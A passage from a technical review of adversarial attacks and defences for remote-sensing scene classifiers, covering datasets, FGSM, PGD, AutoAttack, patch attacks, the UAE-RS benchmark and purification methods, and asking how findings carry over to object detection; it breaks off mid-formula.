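# Adversarially robust scene classification in remote sensing, and how far it transfers to object detection

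## Scene classification, object detection and adversarial examples in overhead images

Remote-sensing scene classification is the task of assigning one land-use or land-cover label, such as "airport" or "forest", to a whole aerial or satellite image. Object detection is the task of finding every object of given classes in such an image and giving each one a box, a class name and a confidence score. Neural networks now do most of this work, but they fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make the model give a wrong output. Researchers have studied how well scene classifiers resist such inputs since 2018, and have given overhead object detectors less attention. How far their findings about classifiers apply to detectors depends on how much the two tasks have in common, which is less than the shared imagery suggests.

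### One car park, two outputs

A 256 × 256 pixel overhead image of a busy car park, at 0.3 m per pixel, covers about 77 m of ground on each side. Given this image, a scene classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score, here "parking". A detector returns dozens of boxes, ideally one per car, and probably a few wrong ones around skips or trolley shelters. If half of the cars leave, the classifier should still return "parking", but the detector should return half as many boxes.

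*Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) describes scene classification as judging the overall content of an image, whereas detection has to localize each object and typically needs much more annotated data. According to *AID* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2016), a "scene" in remote sensing is usually a local area with a clear meaning within a larger image, so a person has already chosen the crop before the classifier gets it.

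Scene classification and object detection can label the same ground differently. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) leaves parking lots out of its detection classes because, like airports, they have no clear outline to box, and it boxes the vehicles instead. Other classes appear in both tasks. *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (Cheng, Han and Lu, 2017) includes airplane, ship and storage tank among the scene classes of its dataset, NWPU-RESISC45, and these are also ordinary detection classes. A classifier trained on those images learns something about how single objects look, although its training never requires it to count or locate them.

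### The datasets

Four scene datasets and two detection datasets recur in this literature. Ground resolution in the table is the length of ground one pixel covers, so a smaller value means finer detail.

| Dataset | Annotation | Images | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Ground resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | one label per image | 2,100 | 21 | 256 × 256 | 0.3 m |
| AID | one label per image | 10,000 | 30 | 600 × 600 | about 8 m to 0.5 m |
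| NWPU-RESISC45 | one label per image | 31,500 | 45 | 256 × 256 | about 30 m to 0.2 m; coarser for four classes |
| EuroSAT | one label per image | 27,000 | 10 | 64 × 64 | 10 m in the visible bands |
| DOTA v1.0 | 188,282 boxes | 2,806 | 15 | about 800 × 800 to 4,000 × 4,000 | mostly finer than 1 m |
| DIOR | 192,472 boxes | 23,463 | 20 | 800 × 800 | 0.5 m to 30 m |

The figures for AID, NWPU-RESISC45 and DOTA come from the papers just named, except DOTA's ground resolution, which comes from *RelationRS* (2021). Cheng and colleagues also describe UC Merced, which dates from 2010. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, built their dataset from images taken by the European satellite Sentinel-2. Li, Wan and colleagues (2019) introduced DIOR in *Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, but the DIOR counts above come from *Generalization-Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection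 in Remote Sensing* (2025). Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, instead list 190,288 objects for DIOR and image widths of up to 13,000 pixels for DOTA v1.0.

Of the four scene datasets, EuroSAT is the least like object detection. Helber and colleagues chose ten classes that are visible at 10 m per pixel, such as forest, pasture, river and industrial buildings. A car is smaller than one pixel, too small to draw a box around, so a classifier has to rely on the colour and texture of the land across a patch 640 m wide. In UC Merced, by contrast, a 4.5 m car is about 15 pixels long.

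Images in the detection datasets can be crowded with objects, which scene labels do not record. DOTA v1.0 has 67 boxes per image on average, and Xia and colleagues mention images of about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels with 1,900 objects. Of its boxes, 57% are only 10 to 50 pixels high. DIOR is sparser, at about eight objects per image. DOTA also has later versions, so a "result on DOTA" is ambiguous unless the version is given. Ding and colleagues report 402,089 boxes for v1.5, on the same 2,806 images as v1.0, and nearly 1.8 million boxes on 11,268 images for v2.0.

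DIOR and DOTA also use different boxes. DIOR's are upright rectangles, while DOTA's have four corners and turn with the object. In a car park with diagonal bays, upright boxes around neighbouring cars overlap so much that a detector can hardly tell the cars apart. Many aerial images are also too large for a graphics processor's memory, so researchers cut them into tiles before detection. *RelationRS* uses tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels that overlap by 500 pixels. A detector's input is therefore often a crop too, but it has not been selected for its meaning.

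### Attacks as maximization of the loss

Let $f$ be a classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $y$ its correct label. Training looks for weights that make a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)$ small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss becomes large. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, write this as a constrained maximization:

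$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines how the perturbation's size is measured. With $p=\infty$, a common choice for faint perturbations, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps. The attack succeeds when $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker runs a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for that label instead.

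The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves a simplified version of the problem. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear, so that $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot g$, where $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Within the budget, this sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient:

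$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

One gradient computation is enough to construct the perturbation. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_k |g_k|$, summed over all pixel values. Even the small car-park image has 196,608 of these across its three colour channels, so changes too small to see at any one pixel can add up to a large effect on the output.

The linear picture breaks down as the perturbation grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking repeated smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

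$$\delta^{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(\delta^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta^{i}, y))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\epsilon$. The projection clips the result back into the budget and into the range of valid pixel values. Xu and colleagues start from $\delta^0 = 0$, but many implementations start from a random point within the budget. A single step from zero with $\alpha = \epsilon$ is the same as FGSM. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps. A model can withstand a one-step attack but fail against a ten-step one, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the attack, the budget and the number of steps are reported with it.

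PGD leaves the loss and the step size to the tester, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, takes most of these choices away. It combines four attacks. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size: one maximizes cross-entropy, the other a loss built from the raw class scores $z$,

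$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. The value turns positive once a wrong class leads. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves it unchanged, so a network with very large scores cannot hide its gradient that way. (The standard version of AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss.) FAB, another member of the ensemble, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack needs no gradients at all: it tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. If $\delta_a$ is the perturbation that attack $a$ finds, an image counts as correct only when

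$$\min_{a=1,\dots,4} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta_a) = y] = 1,$$

that is, when the label survives all four attacks. The whole procedure assumes one vector of class scores per image, and it does not carry over directly to a list of boxes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

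For each batch of images, the inner maximization searches for perturbations that increase the current network's loss, usually with FGSM or a few steps of PGD. The outer minimization then updates the weights on the perturbed images, using their correct labels. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about ten extra gradient computations, which makes training slow. The inner problem is solved only approximately, and training with a weak attack can produce a network that resists little beyond that attack. The objective also does not cover larger perturbation budgets or other kinds of change. A detector's loss can replace the classifier's loss in the brackets.

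### What a detector minimizes

Most detectors have a backbone, a network that extracts features from the image, and a detection head, the layers that turn those features into boxes and classes. The backbone is often pre-trained as a classifier. Xia and colleagues noted in their DOTA paper that researchers were already taking networks pre-trained on large photo collections such as ImageNet and fine-tuning them for aerial detection. Researchers have since done the same with models made for satellite images. *CGEarthEye* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a pre-trained vision model with a separate detector head on DIOR. If robustness learned in classification transfers to a detector, it would most likely do so through the backbone, because the head has no counterpart in the classifier and has to learn its task from the detection data.

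For an image with $N$ objects, of classes $c_j$ and with true boxes $b_j$, the detection loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(p_j, c_j) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}(\hat b_j, b_j)\big] + \sum_{k \in \text{background}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(p_k, \text{none}).$$

The prediction matched to object $j$ consists of class probabilities $p_j$ and a box $\hat b_j$. The box term measures how far that box lies from the true one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The last sum penalizes predictions of objects where there are none. Detectors differ in how they match predictions to objects and in their exact loss terms, but nearly all use some version of these parts.

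An attacker can raise this loss by lowering the detector's confidence in a car until its box disappears, making it classify a small vehicle as a large one, shifting a box off its car, or producing false detections of cars on empty tarmac. A single perturbation affects all terms of the loss at once. The attacker may also maximize only the classification part or only the box part, so two studies that both report "PGD on a detector" may have used different attacks.

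### Robust accuracy and average precision

For a classifier, the score is simple. Robust accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i) = y_i],$$

the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero gives clean accuracy.

Average precision (AP) takes more steps. The overlap between a predicted and a true box is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For AP50, a prediction counts as correct if this overlap is at least 0.5, if the class is right, and if no higher-ranked prediction has already claimed the same object. The evaluator sorts all predictions of a class by confidence and goes down the list, recording at each point the precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under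 the resulting curve,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

with $p(r)$ commonly taken as the best precision at recall $r$ or higher. The mean over all classes is mAP, the measure that *RingMoE* (2025) uses on DIOR.

Suppose the car park holds 60 cars and the detector returns 50 boxes, 45 of them correct. If the five wrong boxes have the lowest confidence, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.75, and AP is 0.75. If they have the highest confidence, AP falls to 0.675, even though the boxes themselves are unchanged. Confidence rankings don't affect accuracy this way, because it depends only on which class comes first for each image.

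For this reason, a robust accuracy of 50% and an AP of 50% under attack do not describe equal robustness. Accuracy weights every image equally, whereas AP pools the boxes of a class over the whole test set, so an image with 1,900 objects can outweigh hundreds of sparse ones. Random guessing among AID's 30 classes is also right about 3% of the time, while boxes placed at random have an AP close to zero. Dividing each score under attack by its clean value removes the difference in starting level, but the resulting ratios are still not equivalent, because accuracy is a share of images and AP depends on the ranking of boxes. It is safer to compare results within one task, by measuring how much a given defence improves the score under the same attack.

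### Patches, faint perturbations and access to the model

Everything so far has assumed a faint change spread over the whole image. An adversarial patch follows a different rule. It is a visible pattern confined to one region, which one can write as

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot q,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $q$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern may use any valid colour, and the limit is on its area and position. Training against changes of at most 8/255 per pixel therefore offers no assurance against a patch, and the reverse holds as well.

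Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, distinguish digital attacks, which alter the pixels after the sensor has captured the image, from physical attacks, which alter the target or the imaging process beforehand. Faint whole-image perturbations are digital because a camera would not pick them up from the real scene. A sensor could record a patch printed on a sheet and placed on a car roof, which partly explains the interest in patches. However, researchers often test patches by pasting them into the image file, which is still a digital attack.

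Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradients in the formulas above. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't access the weights, but can estimate gradients from the model's outputs on many queries, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Mei and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial access. Black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders could do, but a good score on them is weaker evidence of robustness, because the substitute may be a poor match for the target.

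An attacker with full access should also have access to the defence. Some systems use purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. An adaptive attack accounts for this step when computing the perturbation. If a tester computes the perturbation on the classifier alone and then adds purification, the resulting accuracy applies to an attacker who does not know about the purification step.

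## The first attacks on satellite and land-use classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, the earliest study of adversarial examples on ordinary satellite photographs, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) used a patch to find out whether someone on the ground could mislead a classifier that repeatedly receives images of the same place. The main studies of the next three years returned to faint perturbations over the whole image. These are easier to compute, but Czaja and colleagues had already argued that nobody could apply them physically.

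### A patch that has to work on several dates

Czaja and colleagues used images from Functional Map of the World (fMoW), a collection of over a million satellite images from 200 countries, many showing the same place on different dates. Annotators had drawn a box around a building or piece of land in each image and given it one of 63 classes, such as "hospital" or "crop field". The task is still scene classification, because the classifier receives the contents of the box, rescaled to 229 × 229 pixels, and only has to classify them. The attacks targeted CNN-I, a DenseNet (a common type of image network) that the fMoW team had fine-tuned on single colour images.

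The experiment used 66 sequences with at least eight usable images each. An image was usable if CNN-I classified it correctly, the satellite was less than 30 degrees from overhead, clouds hid less than 20% of the scene and the sun was at least 60 degrees above the horizon. The patch was a flat, opaque square in the centre of the scene, made of coloured cells half a metre wide. It had 60, 80 or 100 cells per side, so it measured 30, 40 or 50 m across. The white-box attacks targeted four labels chosen in advance: crop field, hospital, office building and park.

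A satellite may pass over again days later, when the light, the weather and the vegetation have changed, and the attacker can't repaint the patch each time. Czaja and colleagues therefore looked for a single pattern $r$ that would work on $M$ images of the same place. In simplified notation, they minimized

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\; x_i \oplus t_i(r),\; \ell\big) + \lambda\, d_i(r)\Big],$$

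where $x_i$ is the image from date $i$, $t_i$ rescales the pattern to that image's ground resolution, $\oplus$ pastes it in, and $\ell$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The penalty $d_i$ favours patterns that resemble the ground beneath them and follow its strong edges, such as roof lines.

| Patch width | Images used to design it | Attacker's chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
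| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Larger patches did better, as did patches designed on four images instead of one, but the table probably overstates how well a patch works on a new date. Czaja and colleagues measured success across the entire sequence of eight images. If that includes the images used in the design, a patch that worked only on those images could reach 12.5% when designed on one image and 50% when designed on four. Some patches must have worked on other images too, since 19.2% is above 12.5%. Much of the gain from using four design images could still come from the attacker having already seen a larger share of the sequence.

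The last column has a different weakness, which is that the effect of the pattern can't be separated from the effect of covering part of the scene. An opaque square 50 m wide can hide most of a building, and that alone might make a classifier fail. None of the six experiments tested a plain square of the same size for comparison.

The patch's position also affected whether the attack worked. Images of the same place do not line up exactly, so the patch moved slightly from one date to the next. In one sequence, a patch on a helipad made CNN-I classify the image as "office building", but the same patch had no effect on the next, almost identical image. Large sites such as stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks were also hard to attack. Czaja and colleagues suspect this is because every scene is resized to the same pixel dimensions. A 50 m patch covers a quarter of a scene 100 m wide,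 but only 1% of one 500 m wide, where it is about 23 pixels across. Success rates did rise with the number of pixels the patch covered.

### Repainting a whole scene

Czaja and colleagues chose a patch because of the scale of satellite images. An IKONOS satellite image can span 11.3 km at a resolution finer than a metre. To create a faint perturbation physically, an attacker would have to change how everything in view reflects light. Czaja and colleagues call this implausible and expect a practical attack to alter only a few regions of modest size.

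The objection also holds for the much smaller crops in scene datasets. A UC Merced image covers about 0.6 hectares and a EuroSAT image about 41 hectares. To reproduce an FGSM perturbation on the ground, the attacker would have to tint roofs, tarmac, trees and water in a pattern as fine as the pixel grid. The tint would also have to still work despite haze, changing shadows and slight shifts in the pixel grid between satellite passes. Sensors with many spectral bands add a further constraint, because real materials can't produce every combination of values across the bands.

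An attacker who can alter the image file between the sensor and the classifier faces none of these difficulties. A faint perturbation helps this attacker because an analyst who opens the image sees nothing odd. But the same attacker could also replace the image with an older one, and a robust classifier would not help against that.

A defence tested only on faint whole-image changes has therefore been tested against file tampering, but not against a painted sheet on a roof, which requires no access to the data. Testing for that would need patches of a fixed size in metres and images from several dates. Whole-image tests remain useful for comparing how sensitive networks are, since every network can be tested under the same limit on pixel changes.

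Some later papers disguised whole-image changes as clouds, which arouse less suspicion than noise. Examples include *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) and *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object* (Sun, Lin and Yu, 2024). An attacker cannot put a cloud of a chosen shape in the sky, however, and so still needs access to the image file.

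The patch experiments were also digital. Czaja and colleagues pasted the patches into existing images, treated the ground as flat and ignored shadows cast by tall objects. Their results for CNN-I come from these pasted patches, and painted ones could work less well. They proposed physical tests as a next step.

### Two networks and a strict definition of success

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) moved to standard land-use datasets and whole-image perturbations in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*. They used FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), a multi-step attack much like PGD. They attacked InceptionV1, which applies filters of several sizes side by side, and ResNet50, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers. They fine-tuned both networks on UC Merced, on NWPU-RESISC45 and on CLRS, a dataset of 15,000 images in 25 classes.

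An attack counted as successful only if the network labelled the original image correctly with confidence above 0.7 and the attacked image incorrectly with confidence above 0.7. The table gives the number of successes and their share of all attacked images, which Chen and colleagues call the fooling rate.

| Dataset | Images attacked | InceptionV1, FGSM | InceptionV1, BIM | ResNet50, FGSM | ResNet50, BIM |
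|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 1,680 | 0 (0%) | 13 (0.8%) | 1,449 (86.3%) | 1,450 (86.3%) |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 25,200 | 28 (0.1%) | 94 (0.4%) | 3,608 (14.3%) | 3,608 (14.3%) |
| CLRS | 12,000 | 56 (0.5%) | 130 (1.1%) | 1,927 (16.1%) | 1,933 (16.1%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Chen and colleagues report 0.37% and 11.11% for InceptionV1 on NWPU-RESISC45, which must be a mistake, because they also write that the rate for this network stayed below 5%. Four fifths of the attacked images came from the training set, which the networks classified almost perfectly. On unseen images, the networks' clean accuracy ranged from 72% to 90%.

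Chen and colleagues conclude that multi-scale filters protect InceptionV1 and that datasets with richer features make a network harder to fool. The first claim fits the table but is based on only two networks. The second fits only the ResNet50 results, because under both attacks InceptionV1 was fooled less often on UC Merced, the smallest dataset, than on CLRS. Chen and colleagues also argue that having fewer classes puts the class boundaries closer to the images. But UC Merced has 21 classes and CLRS has 25, too small a difference to explain a drop from 86% to 16%. The number of training images differs far more, at 1,345 for UC Merced and 9,600 for CLRS, and seems the more likely cause.

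The attacks themselves may have been weak. BIM, which takes repeated steps, normally does much more damage than the single-step FGSM, but it beat FGSM by at most six images on ResNet50. Chen and colleagues do not state their perturbation budget, so readers cannot tell whether InceptionV1 resisted a strong attack or faced a weak one. The confidence rule also excludes every image that the network misclassified with lower confidence. The successes it does count are more worrying, because a system that sends doubtful images to a human would have accepted them all, including an airplane that one network labelled "beach" with 99.87% confidence.

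### The classes that absorb the errors

The wrong labels, including the airplane's, clustered in a few classes, most often "beach". Chen and colleagues call this attack selectivity. They explain it by the features in the network's last layer, where each image is a point and images with similar features lie close together. A small perturbation can move the point only a short way, so the image tends to end up in a neighbouring class. Neighbouring classes need not look similar to a person.

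To test the idea, Chen and colleagues projected the features into a low-dimensional space with t-SNE, a visualization method, and measured distances to the class centres. In the examples they show, from ResNet50 on UC Merced, the wrong labels were among the five nearest classes. This is suggestive, but t-SNE preserves small neighbourhoods much better than distances between clusters, and they acknowledge that they ignored the shape of the clusters. Most of InceptionV1's errors fell into a handful of classes, while ResNet50's were spread more evenly.

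### Eight networks, optical and radar

Chen followed up with a much larger experiment, *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021), which covered eight networks on six datasets, or 48 combinations. According to a reader's notes on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *《An empirical study of adversarial examples on remote sensing image scene classification》论文阅读*, the four optical datasets were AID, UC Merced, NWPU-RESISC45 and a version of EuroSAT with 13 spectral bands. The other two came from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from microwave echoes. One of them, MSTAR, shows vehicles such as tanks and bulldozers at 0.3 m resolution, so it is closer to object recognition than to land-use classification. The other contains Sentinel-1 satellite images.

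The fooling rates were above 98% in all 48 combinations. UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45 appear in both of Chen's studies, so the data can't explain why the rates are so much higher than in 2019. The more likely reason is that the attacks were stronger. Besides FGSM and BIM, the later study used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest change that alters the label. With no limit on the size of that change, such an attack succeeds on almost any undefended network. It is therefore hard to tell from rates near 100% which network is weaker, and the size of the change is a better measure. InceptionV1's low rates in 2019 are also poor evidence that its architecture protects it, since stronger attacks may succeed where the earlier ones failed.

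The effect of resolution and spectral detail is less clear. According to the abstract of *An Empirical Study*, the problem is less serious for optical images with richer feature information. According to the conclusion, as quoted in the CSDN notes, adversarial examples on optical data stay close to the originals because the images are rich in bands, spatial detail and resolution. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a network that can be fooled by a smaller change is normally considered less robust. The datasets also differ in resolution, image size, number of bands and number of classes all at once. EuroSAT, for example, has coarser pixels than UC Merced but many more bands. A fair test of resolution would coarsen one set of images step by step and keep everything else fixed.

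The abstract gives an average fooling rate of 76.01% for radar. This figure appears to describe examples computed on one network and tested on others, since the direct attacks all had fooling rates above 98%. Xu and colleagues report in their survey that Chen's radar examples transferred between networks more readily than the optical ones, and that the wrong labels on radar images were highly concentrated.

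The larger study also revised the account of attack selectivity. Images of a given class kept being mistaken for the same few other classes, whichever of the eight networks and four attacks was used. Chen and the new co-authors attribute this to the data, specifically the number and quality of the training images and the similarity between classes. The 2019 contrast between InceptionV1 and ResNet50 may therefore have arisen because so few attacks on InceptionV1 succeeded, 13 on all of UC Merced.

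### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Between Chen's two studies, Yonghao Xu, Bo Du and Liangpei Zhang (2020) ran targeted and untargeted attacks on land-use classifiers. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* reports that both used FGSM. In the later survey, Xu and colleagues present the untargeted tests as a complement to the patch study by Czaja's group, which had tried to make classifiers output particular labels. When attacked, most leading networks of the time gave wrong labels with very high confidence, as ResNet50 had in Chen's tests.

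A robustness score depends heavily on whether the attack was targeted or untargeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it gives the lower accuracy and is the stricter test of a defence. The 50 m patch designed on one image produced the intended label in 19.2% of cases and some wrong label in 50.8%, so a tester who counted only targeted successes would have missed more than half of the errors. Targeted tests are still useful because some errors have worse consequences than others. In an example from the survey, a perturbation makes AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow network, label an airplane "runway". An analyst looking for aircraft might still check that image, but would probably skip one labelled "beach".

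Xu, Du and Zhang also found that adversarial examples computed on AlexNet lowered the accuracy of deeper networks. They then trained classifiers on adversarial examples, but tested them only against FGSM. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) later based a black-box attack on the transfer of adversarial examples between networks.

### From classifiers to the networks inside detectors

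By 2021 there was good evidence that ordinary training gives a land-use classifier almost no protection against an attacker who knows its weights and can edit its input. This held for optical and radar images and for networks of very different design. Measuring the improvement from a later defence requires a baseline, such as the robust accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 on AID at 8/255. Such a baseline is much harder to extract from these studies, because a fooling rate can't serve as one when the attack's budget is unstated or unlimited.

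None of these studies made a physical patch or photographed one from above. The 2021 study, as quoted in the CSDN notes, ends by conceding that a perturbation over the whole image cannot be applied in a real scene with ground objects of various sizes. Czaja's group had made a similar argument three years earlier. Attackers without access to the model also received little attention, and most attack methods in remote sensing were still white-box in 2024, according to *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*.

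These studies did not test object detection, though Czaja et al. and Chen et al. both named it as future work. Chen et al. warned that detection processes an image differently from classification, and noted that many remote-sensing detectors are built on ResNet, the model family that did worst in their tests. A detector with an ordinarily trained ResNet50 backbone may well have the same weakness. But the attacks in these studies only had to change one label per image, and no study measured how many of a detector's boxes would remain after an attack.

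## UAE-RS, a fixed set of adversarial land-use images, and the defenses scored on it

Early attack studies gave defenders no common test because each group attacked its own networks at its own settings. In 2022, Yonghao Xu and Pedram Ghamisi provided one, the UAE-RS dataset, in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. It contains attacked copies of 1,050 UC Merced images and 5,000 AID images, half of each collection. Anyone can measure a classifier's accuracy on these images without programming an attack. The defences since tested on UAE-RS mainly use purification, which can leave a deployed classifier unchanged, whereas adversarial training requires retraining it.

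### One surrogate and a composite image

Xu and Ghamisi computed their perturbations on a single ResNet18, used as a surrogate, to fool networks the attacker had never seen. The usual attacks do this poorly because a perturbation computed from a surrogate's output follows that network's class boundaries, which differ from those of other networks. On AID, the much larger RegNetX-16GF misclassified 11.5% of FGSM images computed on AlexNet, compared with about 4% of images without any attack.

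The attack behind the scene images in UAE-RS, called Mixcut, works on the surrogate's first pooling layer, close to the input. The attacker assembles a composite image $v$ from ten horizontal strips, each cut from a training image of a different class. The attacker then alters the target image until its features in that layer resemble those of the composite. If $h_k$ is the $k$-th feature value in the layer, $x'$ the altered image and $\theta_s$ the surrogate's weights, the attack increases

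$$-\sum_k h_k(x')\log\frac{h_k(x')}{h_k(v)} \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_s, x', y).$$

The sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Because of the minus sign, increasing the expression brings the two sets of features closer together. The last term is the ordinary classification loss, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.005. A related method, Mixup-Attack, averages the ten images instead of cutting them into strips. Both methods take five steps and use momentum, adding each new gradient to a running sum of the earlier ones so that the direction of the attack changes less from step to step.

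The size of the perturbations is unclear. Xu and Ghamisi set the perturbation level and the step size to 1 without giving a unit. They also divide the gradient by its largest absolute value instead of taking its sign, so most pixel values move by less than a full step. The attacked images look nearly unchanged to a person, but the description alone is not enough to match them to a perturbation budget such as 8/255.

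### Shared early features

Networks with very different designs tend to learn similar features near the input, such as edges, colour contrasts and fine textures. In Xu and Ghamisi's illustration, the feature maps from the first pooling layers of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 look alike. If a perturbation makes the early features of an airplane image resemble a patchwork of ten scenes in ResNet18, it should do much the same in DenseNet121, and every later layer then receives misleading input.

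The experiments only partly support this explanation. Xu and Ghamisi used ResNet18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, added the attack's components one at a time, and recorded the share of images that Inception-v3 misclassified.

| Components | Mixcut, UC Merced | Mixcut, AID | Mixup, UC Merced | Mixup, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 31.7% | 56.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
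| With the early-feature term | 43.1% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| With momentum as well | 64.3% | 76.5% | 70.9% | 77.0% |

The early-feature term contributed more than momentum only for Mixup on UC Merced. For Mixcut, momentum added two to three times as much as the feature term. Xu and Ghamisi did not test momentum without the feature term, and the five attacks they compared theirs with do not use momentum, so part of Mixcut's lead over those attacks may come from momentum rather than from early features.

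Which attack works better also depends on whether the network labels whole images or individual pixels. UAE-RS includes a few images for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, Mixup made the segmentation network SegNet mislabel 71.6% of the pixels, compared with 44.3% for Mixcut. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that Mixcut's strips only rearrange where things are, which confuses a network that gives one label per image more than one that labels each pixel. A detector also makes separate predictions for separate places, so the attack that works best against scene classifiers may not work best against detectors.

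### Sixteen networks on the stored images

Xu and Ghamisi ran sixteen networks on the clean test images and on the stored adversarial ones. The table gives the accuracy of seven of these networks.

| Network | UC Merced, clean | UC Merced, UAE-RS | AID, clean | AID, UAE-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.3% | 30.9% | 89.7% | 18.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.0% | 19.5% | 90.0% | 13.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 96.3% | 24.9% | 93.0% | 23.5% |
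| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 95.9% | 3.0% | 94.8% | 0.02% |
| ResNet50 | 96.8% | 25.5% | 92.7% | 6.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 97.0% | 17.1% | 95.5% | 10.2% |
| RegNetX-8GF | 97.1% | 40.8% | 96.2% | 19.2% |

The attack was white-box for ResNet18, which labelled one AID image in 5,000 correctly, far worse than guessing. The other fifteen networks fell to between 17% and 41% accuracy on UC Merced and between 6% and 23% on AID, although the attacker had used none of them.

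Xu and Ghamisi conclude that deeper networks resist black-box attacks better. Some UC Merced results support this, since ResNeXt101 kept 33.5% and the shallower ResNeXt50 26.8%. On AID, however, the shallow AlexNet did better than every ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet. Similarity to the surrogate, ResNet18, may matter more than depth. The weakest unseen network on AID was ResNet50, which belongs to the same family.

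### Three ways to clean an image

*Perturbation-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) introduces PSGAN, which combines purification with retraining. In a generative adversarial network, a generator usually learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to spot the fakes. PSGAN's generator learns to produce perturbations instead. The method scales the perturbation, subtracts it from an attacked image, and trains the classifier on the result along with clean and adversarial images. These imperfectly cleaned images stand in for attacks the defender has not anticipated.

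In July 2022 Xu, Yu and Ghamisi, in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, proposed a purifier, TGDN, that leaves the classifier alone. They attacked clean training images with a multi-step version of FGSM and trained a network $T$ to undo the damage. For a clean image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, the training minimizes

$$|T(x')-x| \;+\; \lambda\,\|\phi(T(x'))-\phi(x)\| \;+\; \|p(T(x'))-p(x)\|,$$

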